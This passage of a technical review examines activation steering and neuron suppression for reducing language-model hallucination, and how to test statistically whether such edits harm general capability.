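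*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with AUSteer, a method that changes at most 100 individual activations. AUSteer compares pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each activation is higher in the good one. If an activation is higher in the good answer in 80% of pairs, AUSteer multiplies it by 1 + 0.8α, where α is the overall strength. If an activation is lower in the good answer in 90% of pairs, AUSteer multiplies it by 1 − 0.9α.

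Changing selected activations by varying strengths raised Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy on five tests of common sense and mathematics from 78.2% to 84.0%. With randomly chosen activations, accuracy was 79.1%, so most of the gain depended on choosing the right ones. Using the same strength for every selected activation lowered accuracy only slightly, to 83.0%.

Feng and colleagues measured these gains on the tasks they tuned the method for, so the results don't show what happens to other abilities. As described earlier, a different group found that AUSteer had almost no effect when used to introduce a concept. Feng and colleagues also report that strengthening useful activations consistently worked better than suppressing unhelpful ones, which is discouraging for an approach based only on suppression.

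Adjusting the strength seems to matter more in some other settings. When Sun and colleagues replaced Steer2Edit's soft threshold with a hard one that kept the same number of components, Llama lost a further 4.5 points on the other tests and 1.7 points in truthfulness. *TRACESTEER* (2026) works with models that write by gradually refining a whole text. It also reports substantially worse results on TruthfulQA with a fixed strength than with one that depends on the model's uncertainty.

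### Acting only when an error is likely

A gate switches an intervention on for some inputs and off for others. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and suppression would correct 4 of its errors but make 3 of its right answers wrong. Applying suppression to every question would raise the score to 61.

Suppose a detector turns on suppression for 78% of the errors and 22% of the right answers. If it works equally well on the answers that suppression would change, suppression corrects about 3.1 errors and spoils 0.7 right answers, and the score rises to about 62.5. Selective suppression therefore loses about a fifth of the benefit but avoids nearly four fifths of the harm. If the detector is no better than guessing, as some were outside their own domain, benefit and harm shrink by the same proportion.

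A gate could turn a loss into a gain. When Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine neurons in Gemma, accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Suppression might have corrected 3 answers in 100 and made 5.4 wrong. If so, suppression with the gate from the example would correct 2.3 and make 1.2 wrong, a net gain of 1.1 points. If suppression corrected no answers, no gate could produce a gain.

The best demonstration of gating is *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026), which deals with toxic language. *GAPS* adds two tests to methods that already decide at which tokens to steer. The first test excludes units of the model's running vector that don't reliably distinguish toxic from harmless text. The second allows each remaining unit to be steered only when its current value is more typical of toxic text than of harmless text. If a unit averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with equal spread,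 the method steers it only when its value is above 1.

Fereidouni and colleagues set a fixed limit on the loss of capability. Within that limit, an existing method cut the share of toxic continuations in Gemma-3-4B from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the two tests lowered it to 0.48%. They did not test truthfulness, where errors are harder to recognise.

### A policy that chooses a change for each question

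*LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a policy to choose a temporary change for each input. The policy first picks a group of neurons, such as one associated with language, then an operation (adding noise, zeroing or scaling) and a strength. Each neuron also has a learned weight between 0 and 1, which the method multiplies by the neuron's estimated importance for the current input. A neuron with a weight of 0.8 and an importance of 0.5 therefore gets 40% of the change.

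During training, the policy's reward increases when hallucination falls and also depends on changes in relevance and fluency. A Llama-2-7B model scores open-ended answers on all three. For multiple-choice questions, the reward depends on whether the chosen option is correct.

The next table shows the main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent. MC1 is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model ranks the one correct answer first. In StoryCloze, the model chooses the more sensible ending for a short story. The last column gives the best of three simpler steering methods.

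| Test | No change | LLM-CAS | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 41.60 | 44.31 | 43.50 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 33.41 | 35.47 | 34.88 |
| StoryCloze | 65.06 | 76.04 | 74.65 |
| Average of four multiple-choice tests | 68.78 | 73.68 | 73.36 |

The 2.71-point gain on TriviaQA is one of the few improvements on ordinary factual questions from any method of this kind. But choosing a change for each question added little. On the multiple-choice tests, it averaged only 0.32 points higher than the best simpler method, which adds the same vector to every input. The largest gain was on StoryCloze, which doesn't test factual knowledge.

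In written answers to TruthfulQA, the share of true answers rose from 66.8% to 75.1%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99.5% to 94.2%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers that contain fewer claims. The composite score rose from 66.5 to 70.8, but such scores aren't comparable between papers. Unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 31.9 in *TruthX*, 57.6 in the LANCET study and 66.5 here, presumably because the prompts and judging models differ.

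The results for Mistral-7B are hard to interpret. It scored 21.5% on StoryCloze before the intervention and 34.4% after it. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two endings, so they may again reflect the format of its answers more than its grasp of the story.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues report no separate test of whether the model keeps its other abilities. Their ablations show that this kind of change can do harm. Choosing the operation and strength at random lowered the multiple-choice average to 65.7%, about 3 points below the unmodified model, and choosing the neurons at random as well lowered it to 63.4%. A useful check would be to train the policy on factual questions, freeze it, and then test the model on mathematics, coding and translation.

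Running the method also takes more computation than a fixed edit. The policy uses scores for the model's unmodified answer, so the system has to write and grade that answer before it can improve it. Calculating each neuron's importance for the input can require many extra passes through the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on eight A100 graphics processors and plot the time for each stage, but an operator would need to compare the total time per answer with that of the unmodified model. On multiple-choice questions, the scores depend on the correct option, so a fair test has to withhold those scores from the policy.

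Steer2Edit adds no computation when the model runs, because it changes the weights once. Sun and colleagues say their search for good settings takes only minutes per model.

### A better trade-off or none at all?

An intervention improves the trade-off if it makes a model more truthful than other methods do at the same level of general capability, but it eliminates the trade-off only if the model stays as capable as the unmodified one.

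The amount of capability lost with Steer2Edit varies widely between models. The clearest example is its use for safety, where the aim is to make models refuse harmful requests disguised to get past their training. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, it raised the refusal rate from 66.6% to 97.0%, compared with 79.4% for the best steering setting, but lowered the average on the three capability tests from 51.8% to 35.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the refusal rate from 73.9% to 98.2%, again beating steering, and lowered capability by only 0.6 points.

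Sun and colleagues have shown a better trade-off for truthfulness, and it may be very small with Claude's labels. LANCET's results would eliminate the trade-off if they held up in current models and on abilities that the filter didn't protect. LLM-CAS has shown modest gains on factual questions, but it makes answers less informative, and its other effects are unknown.

None of these results isolates the effect of suppressing feed-forward neurons, because Steer2Edit and LLM-CAS can also strengthen components, and LANCET combines suppression with a filter that nobody has tested separately. A direct test could compare uniform suppression of one current model's H-Neurons with gated suppression and with an edit that removes only the part of each neuron's output that makes answers less truthful. If neither selective method produces more correct answers than uniform suppression at the same level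 of general capability, the problem with targeting these neurons isn't a lack of precision.

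## Why can a few benchmarks not rule out a trade-off?

A clear loss on one task is enough to refute the claim that suppression does no harm, but good results support that claim only for the tasks tested. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the mildest suppression of programming neurons looked harmless on one programming test but not on another. Even on the tasks tested, benchmarks can miss losses that are too small to detect.

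Researchers who claim no harm should therefore state which tasks the claim covers and how large a loss the data rule out. Such claims are common in work on compression, which shrinks a model to save memory and computation. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a threshold, set in advance, for what counted as a negligible difference.

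### How to show that a loss is small

Researchers who test drugs have the same problem. A treatment that is cheaper or has fewer side effects doesn't need to work better than the standard one, but it must not be much worse. They test this with a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial, they fix a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The treatment passes only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

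The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) advises American drug companies on when to use a non-inferiority design. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, asks for a 95% interval and wants companies to justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic in children with pneumonia. The researchers had set a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the data ruled out a loss of 8 points but not a loss of 3. A doctor who found a 3-point loss unacceptable would have needed a larger trial.

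Papers on language models more often report that a loss was not statistically significant, which is a weaker result. The invented examples below use a margin of 2 points.

| Change in score | 90% interval | Significantly worse? | Loss of 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | −4.0 to +3.0 | No | No |
| −0.2 | −1.5 to +1.1 | No | Yes |
| −4.0 | −5.5 to −2.5 | Yes | No |

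The first two models each lost half a point. The first model's score comes from a very large test, so its loss is almost certainly real but too small to matter. The second model's score comes from a small test, and is consistent with anything from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 4. A researcher who looks only for statistically significant losses would reject the first model and accept the second, and could make almost any model pass by using fewer questions.

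Inconclusive results like the one in the second row are the norm. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In about 71% of them, the data neither showed a difference nor ruled out a 2-point difference.

### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the original and the suppressed model answer the same n questions. Each question counts as +1 if only the suppressed model gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the change in accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the true change is zero, the standard error of this average is √(d/n). Here d is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, so questions that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the uncertainty.

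The number of questions needed to rule out a loss of δ is then

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ δ²

The 1.645 gives a model that has really lost δ at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives an unharmed model an 80% chance. Kübler and colleagues treat 10% as a typical value of d for compressed models. Ruling out a loss of 1 point then takes about 6,200 questions, and a test of 500 questions can rule out only losses of about 3.5 points or more.

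The next table applies the formula to some common tests and shows the smallest loss, in percentage points, that each can rule out at three values of d.

| Test | Questions | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
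| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The full MMLU is the only one of these tests that can rule out a 1-point loss. Suppressing a few neurons may change fewer answers than compression does, in which case smaller tests would be enough. A short pilot run would give the value of d.

Testing both models on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If they answered different questions and each got about half right, ruling out a loss of 1 percentage point would take about 31,000 questions per model.

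In other ways these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that suppression does no harm. If suppression lowers the score by half a point and the margin is 1 point, the test must distinguish values only half a point apart, which takes four times as many questions. Singh uses the same formula to plan equivalence tests, which must rule out gains as well as losses. An unchanged model would pass an equivalence test planned this way only about 60% of the time, so Singh's figures are too low for equivalence, although they are right for non-inferiority.

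Testing several abilities also raises the number of questions needed for each. Suppose a harmless intervention has an 80% chance of passing each of eleven tests, the number Yang and colleagues used for steering. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all eleven is about 9%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 13,700 questions per ability instead of 6,200.

### Choosing the margin

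The margin, or the largest loss that still counts as negligible, should reflect how much a loss matters to users. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement, instead of picking a round number. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed its margin in advance at 2 points, but only because that was the smallest difference a test with 2,000 items could detect. Fixing the margin in advance guards against changing it after seeing the results, but it doesn't show whether users would notice a 2-point loss.

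A margin chosen after the results are known is much less useful, since anyone can pick one slightly larger than the loss they found. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) openly uses a 3-point margin chosen afterwards.

For neuron suppression, the margin should arguably also be smaller than the gain the researcher hopes for. If suppression prevents two false answers in every hundred, few people would accept a 3-point loss in reasoning. So far, suppressing selected neurons has changed accuracy on ordinary factual questions by at most 2.4 points. A margin of about 1 point therefore seems reasonable, but most of the tests in the table are too small to rule out a loss of that size.

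### How certain is the gain in correct titles?

The same arithmetic applies to claimed benefits. When Chen and colleagues suppressed 224 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the share of correct titles in its references rose from 76.3% to 82.8%. Each condition had about 100 references, from 10 topics, 2 citation styles and 5 references per prompt. The model writes a different list each time, so the references can't be paired, and the standard error is

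√(0.763 × 0.237 ÷ 100 + 0.828 × 0.172 ÷ 100) ≈ 5.7 points

The gain of 6.5 points has a rough 95% interval of −5 to +18 points. The gain of 6.2 points for author names is just as uncertain. Either gain could be real or due to chance.

References on the same topic aren't independent, which adds to the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found that title accuracy ranged from near 0% on some topics to over 90% on others. If whether a title is correct has a correlation of 0.2 within a topic, for example, 100 references in groups of ten contain about as much information as 36 independent ones. But both conditions used the same topics, so some of the differences in difficulty between topics cancel out.

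Calculating the gain separately for each topic would account for both effects, but would leave only ten gains to compare. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for grouped data that relies on large-sample approximations. Another common method is to resample whole groups, but *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that this can't make up for having very few groups.

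The significance tests that Chen and colleagues report don't establish whether there is a trade-off. They treat the five fields of a reference as five observations, and with five pairs the lowest possible p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, which is the value reported for the harm from amplification. The tests compare suppression with random neurons (p = 0.062), but not with the unmodified model.

Detecting a true gain of 6.5 points with 80% power would take about 600 independent references per condition. The first part of the same study covered 50 topics and 8 citation styles, so a larger experiment would be practical. Adding topics would help more than adding styles, because the model may list the same papers again in a different style.

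### Equal scores can hide changed answers

Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* with quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. On seven tasks, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

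A disturbance can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. In Llama-2-70B, the average gap on MMLU was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

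Almost any disturbance to a model will make some of its wrong answers right. Corrected answers are therefore evidence that suppressing the selected neurons reveals hidden knowledge only if suppressing random neurons corrects fewer answers.

Later work found the same pattern on a larger scale. In Singh's collection, the typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right.

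Flips aren't always a sign of harm. Kübler and colleagues point out that they occur even when nobody has changed the model, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the system processes together. Researchers should therefore run the original model twice and count the answers that flip.

Dutta and colleagues did find some visible harm on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded. Most quantization schemes lowered Llama-2-70B's score by about 5%, and by up to 10% in the second turn. The 4-bit version ignored instructions more often, for example by leaving out the sentence a story was supposed to begin with. However, some smaller models scored slightly higher after compression, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the grading.

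The number of flips in each direction would also clarify the 2.4-point loss that Cavus and colleagues found in Gemma 3 4B. In a single run of 500 questions, a net loss of 12 answers has a p-value below 0.001 only if no wrong answer became right. If they pooled all five runs, the p-value could be that low even if suppression corrected as many as 135 of 2,500 answers and turned 195 right answers wrong. A gate could help only if suppression corrected some answers.

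### What is wrong with TruthfulQA?

The evidence for many of the methods described so far relies on TruthfulQA. Its questions are about popular misconceptions, so a model can score higher on it and still make up obscure facts, such as a minor novelist's birthplace, just as often.

The wording of the answers is another weakness. When the false answer is that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the true one may be that nothing in particular happens. An intervention that makes a model prefer cautious or negative statements could raise its score without improving its access to facts. In the version where the model writes its own answers, evasive replies also raise the score.

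Even a broken model can score well, as one did in an ablation of Steer2Edit. The questions have also been public since 2021, so developers may have trained their models on them.

Researchers often use half of a benchmark's questions to build an intervention and the other half to test it. No question appears in both halves, but the halves still share a style and a subject. Success on the second half is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere, especially since Lee and colleagues found that truth directions differ greatly between datasets.

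The gains on TruthfulQA are often more than 10 points, too large to be due to chance. It is much less clear how the methods affect answers to ordinary factual questions, and the only way to find out is to test them on such questions.

### Tuning on the test

A test is also weaker evidence when researchers have used it to make decisions, as Gao and colleagues did with TriviaQA and Wang, Li and colleagues did with PDTB.

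Choosing the best of many settings has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tests 20 combinations of scaling factor and neuron list on 500 questions, and none has any real effect. If 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, each measured change in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will look about 2.6 points better than the original by luck alone. Results on the same questions usually vary together, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it. The researcher can remove it by testing the chosen setting once on a fresh set of questions.

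### What short answers miss

Most of the tests above ask for one letter, a number or a few words, and a loss that is negligible there can become serious in longer tasks. A model that uses tools such as a search engine and a calculator might have to get 100 steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the model finishes 37% of its tasks. If suppression lowers that rate to 98.5%, it finishes 22%. The half-point loss per step would pass a test with a 1-point margin, but the share of tasks finished falls by 15 points.

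Real agents can detect and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect may be smaller. It could also be larger if suppression makes them worse at detecting them.

In long texts and conversations, a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Some faults appear only over time, like the repetition that built up over ten turns when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama.

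Averages also hide losses in rare domains. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions. If suppression destroyed a model's knowledge of one of them, so that it got 25 questions right by guessing instead of 65, its overall score would fall by less than 0.3 points. The same could happen with an unusual programming language or a human language that is rare in the test data. Researchers can score each subject separately, but if 10% of answers flip, 100 questions are only enough to rule out losses of about 8 points or more.

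### A method "without performance degradation"

A claim that a method preserves performance can still leave a trade-off possible. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Its method, MPD, looks for directions in the model's internal vectors that appear only with such inventions, then removes those directions from the weights most closely aligned with them. The paper reports a 23.4% reduction in hallucination while keeping 97.4% of general generative capability.

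A model that scores 80 loses about 2 points if it keeps 97.4% of its score. Zhu and colleagues don't say how large a loss would have counted as degradation. The title implies that this loss is acceptable, though only some users would accept it.

It is also unclear what the 97.4% figure measures. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to two benchmarks, LLaVA-Bench and MME. But every LLaVA-Bench score they report went up, and they used only 4 of MME's 14 tasks, chosen because they relate to hallucination. The figure does match one published result, in which the BLEU score of the model LLaVA-1.5 fell from 15.72 to 15.31, or 97.4% of its original value. BLEU measures how closely a caption's wording matches a reference caption. The match may be a coincidence, but if the figure does come from this result, it is weak evidence about general capability.

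The other results for LLaVA-1.5 are mixed. Its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, rose from 35.7 to 36.5, but its average rating on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 0 to 6, fell from 2.26 to 1.57. An average that leaves out a fall this large can't show that the method does little harm on most tasks, though that may well be true. The main captioning test also limited answers to 64 tokens, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that automated benchmarks may miss problems with coherence in longer texts.

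### Comparing every prediction with the original

Instead of testing one ability after another, a researcher could measure how much suppression changes the model's predictions in general. One way to do this is with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Li and colleagues used to check their steering. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, known as Pinsker's inequality. For any score between 0 and 1,

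change in average score ≤ √(KL ÷ 2)

The guarantee covers every possible way of scoring the answers. If the divergence over a whole answer were 0.0002 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of KL), no score could change by more than 1 point.

In practice the bound is usually too loose to help, because the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. At 0.001 nats per token, an answer of 200 tokens has a total divergence of 0.2 nats, and the bound is √0.1, or about 0.32. A model with 60% accuracy could then end up anywhere from 28% to 92%. To guarantee a change of at most 1 point over 200 tokens, the divergence would have to be at most one millionth of a nat per token.

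The guarantee holds only for the prompts the researcher sampled, so a small divergence on encyclopedia articles doesn't rule out a large loss in programming ability. It also holds only if the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. If the model always picks the most likely word, and two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities can switch which one it picks and turn a right answer into a wrong one.

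In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how often this happens in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of tokens at which the model's first choice changed was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, but the constant of proportionality varied about fourfold between models and types of text. At 0.001 nats per token, Felicio's range implies one to four changed choices in 200 tokens. How much these changes matter depends on which tokens they affect, since changing a digit is more likely to make an answer wrong than changing a comma.

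Two changes to a model can produce the same divergence but have very different effects on accuracy. In Gemma-3-4B, Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights that both produced a divergence of 0.10 nats on school mathematics and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8. Felicio tested compression and random noise rather than neuron suppression, but there is no obvious reason why divergence would predict harm better for suppression.

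Divergence is more useful for choosing which answers to inspect. A researcher could run the original and the suppressed model on a wide range of prompts, sort the prompts by divergence, and read the answers that changed most. This might reveal a damaged skill that no benchmark covers.

### What an adequate test would look like

Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether Gemma 3 4B kept its other abilities, so general damage could explain the drop in accuracy they found. They call this test the most important follow-up for anyone who wants to intervene on such neurons. The model is small enough for an ordinary research group to run the test.

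The group would first publish the truth measure it hopes to improve, the abilities it wants to protect, and a margin for each. It would then use one set of questions to choose the neurons and the scaling factor, trying values such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Finally, it would test one setting on new questions, where that setting would have to improve the truth measure without harming the protected abilities.

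Suppressing random neurons is a necessary control, and one random set isn't enough, since single sets have changed scores by 20 points or more in some studies. With 19 random sets from the same layers, a selected set with no special effect would have only a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. The random neurons should contribute about as much to their layers' output as the selected ones do, because suppressing nearly inactive neurons would be too easy a comparison. A second control, which Cavus and colleagues propose, would be to suppress unselected neurons that correlate with the selected ones.

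The suppressed model should also be compared with an original model that declines equally often, since the original can be made more cautious without suppression. In the worked example at the start, suppression raised the number of declined questions from 10 to 30 and left 46 right and 24 wrong answers. The group could make the original decline 30 questions too, by discarding the 20 answers it was least sure of. Suppression would be worse than this simple confidence threshold if the threshold left 48 right and 22 wrong answers, but better if it left 43 right and 27 wrong.

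Another easy alternative is to prompt the model to answer only when it is sure, which requires no access to the model's internals. There is little reason to use suppression unless it does better than this prompt at the same level of side effects.

The questions should come from fields that weren't used to choose the neurons, such as law or medicine if the neurons were chosen using trivia. The tasks should include long reports with every factual claim checked, conversations of ten or more turns, tool use, and less common languages. Some prompts should contain true documents that contradict what the model learned in training, to test whether the model still follows them.

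Benchmark scores can also depend on how answers are graded. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting final answers raised one unmodified model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would show whether an apparent loss of ability is only a change of format.

Testing 6,200 short-answer questions per ability is feasible with a model of this size. Long reports and tool tasks take far more resources, and few groups could check thousands of them. Kübler and colleagues suggest reducing the work by leaving out questions whose answers are unlikely to flip. They cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half and kept most of the informative questions. But suppression may flip different answers than compression does, so a group testing suppression would need to check this first.

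If the results still can't rule out a trade-off, researchers can report the confidence interval and state which losses it does not rule out. Publishing every answer from both models would let others count how many answers changed between correct and incorrect, apply a stricter limit on acceptable loss, or add their own results to the comparison.
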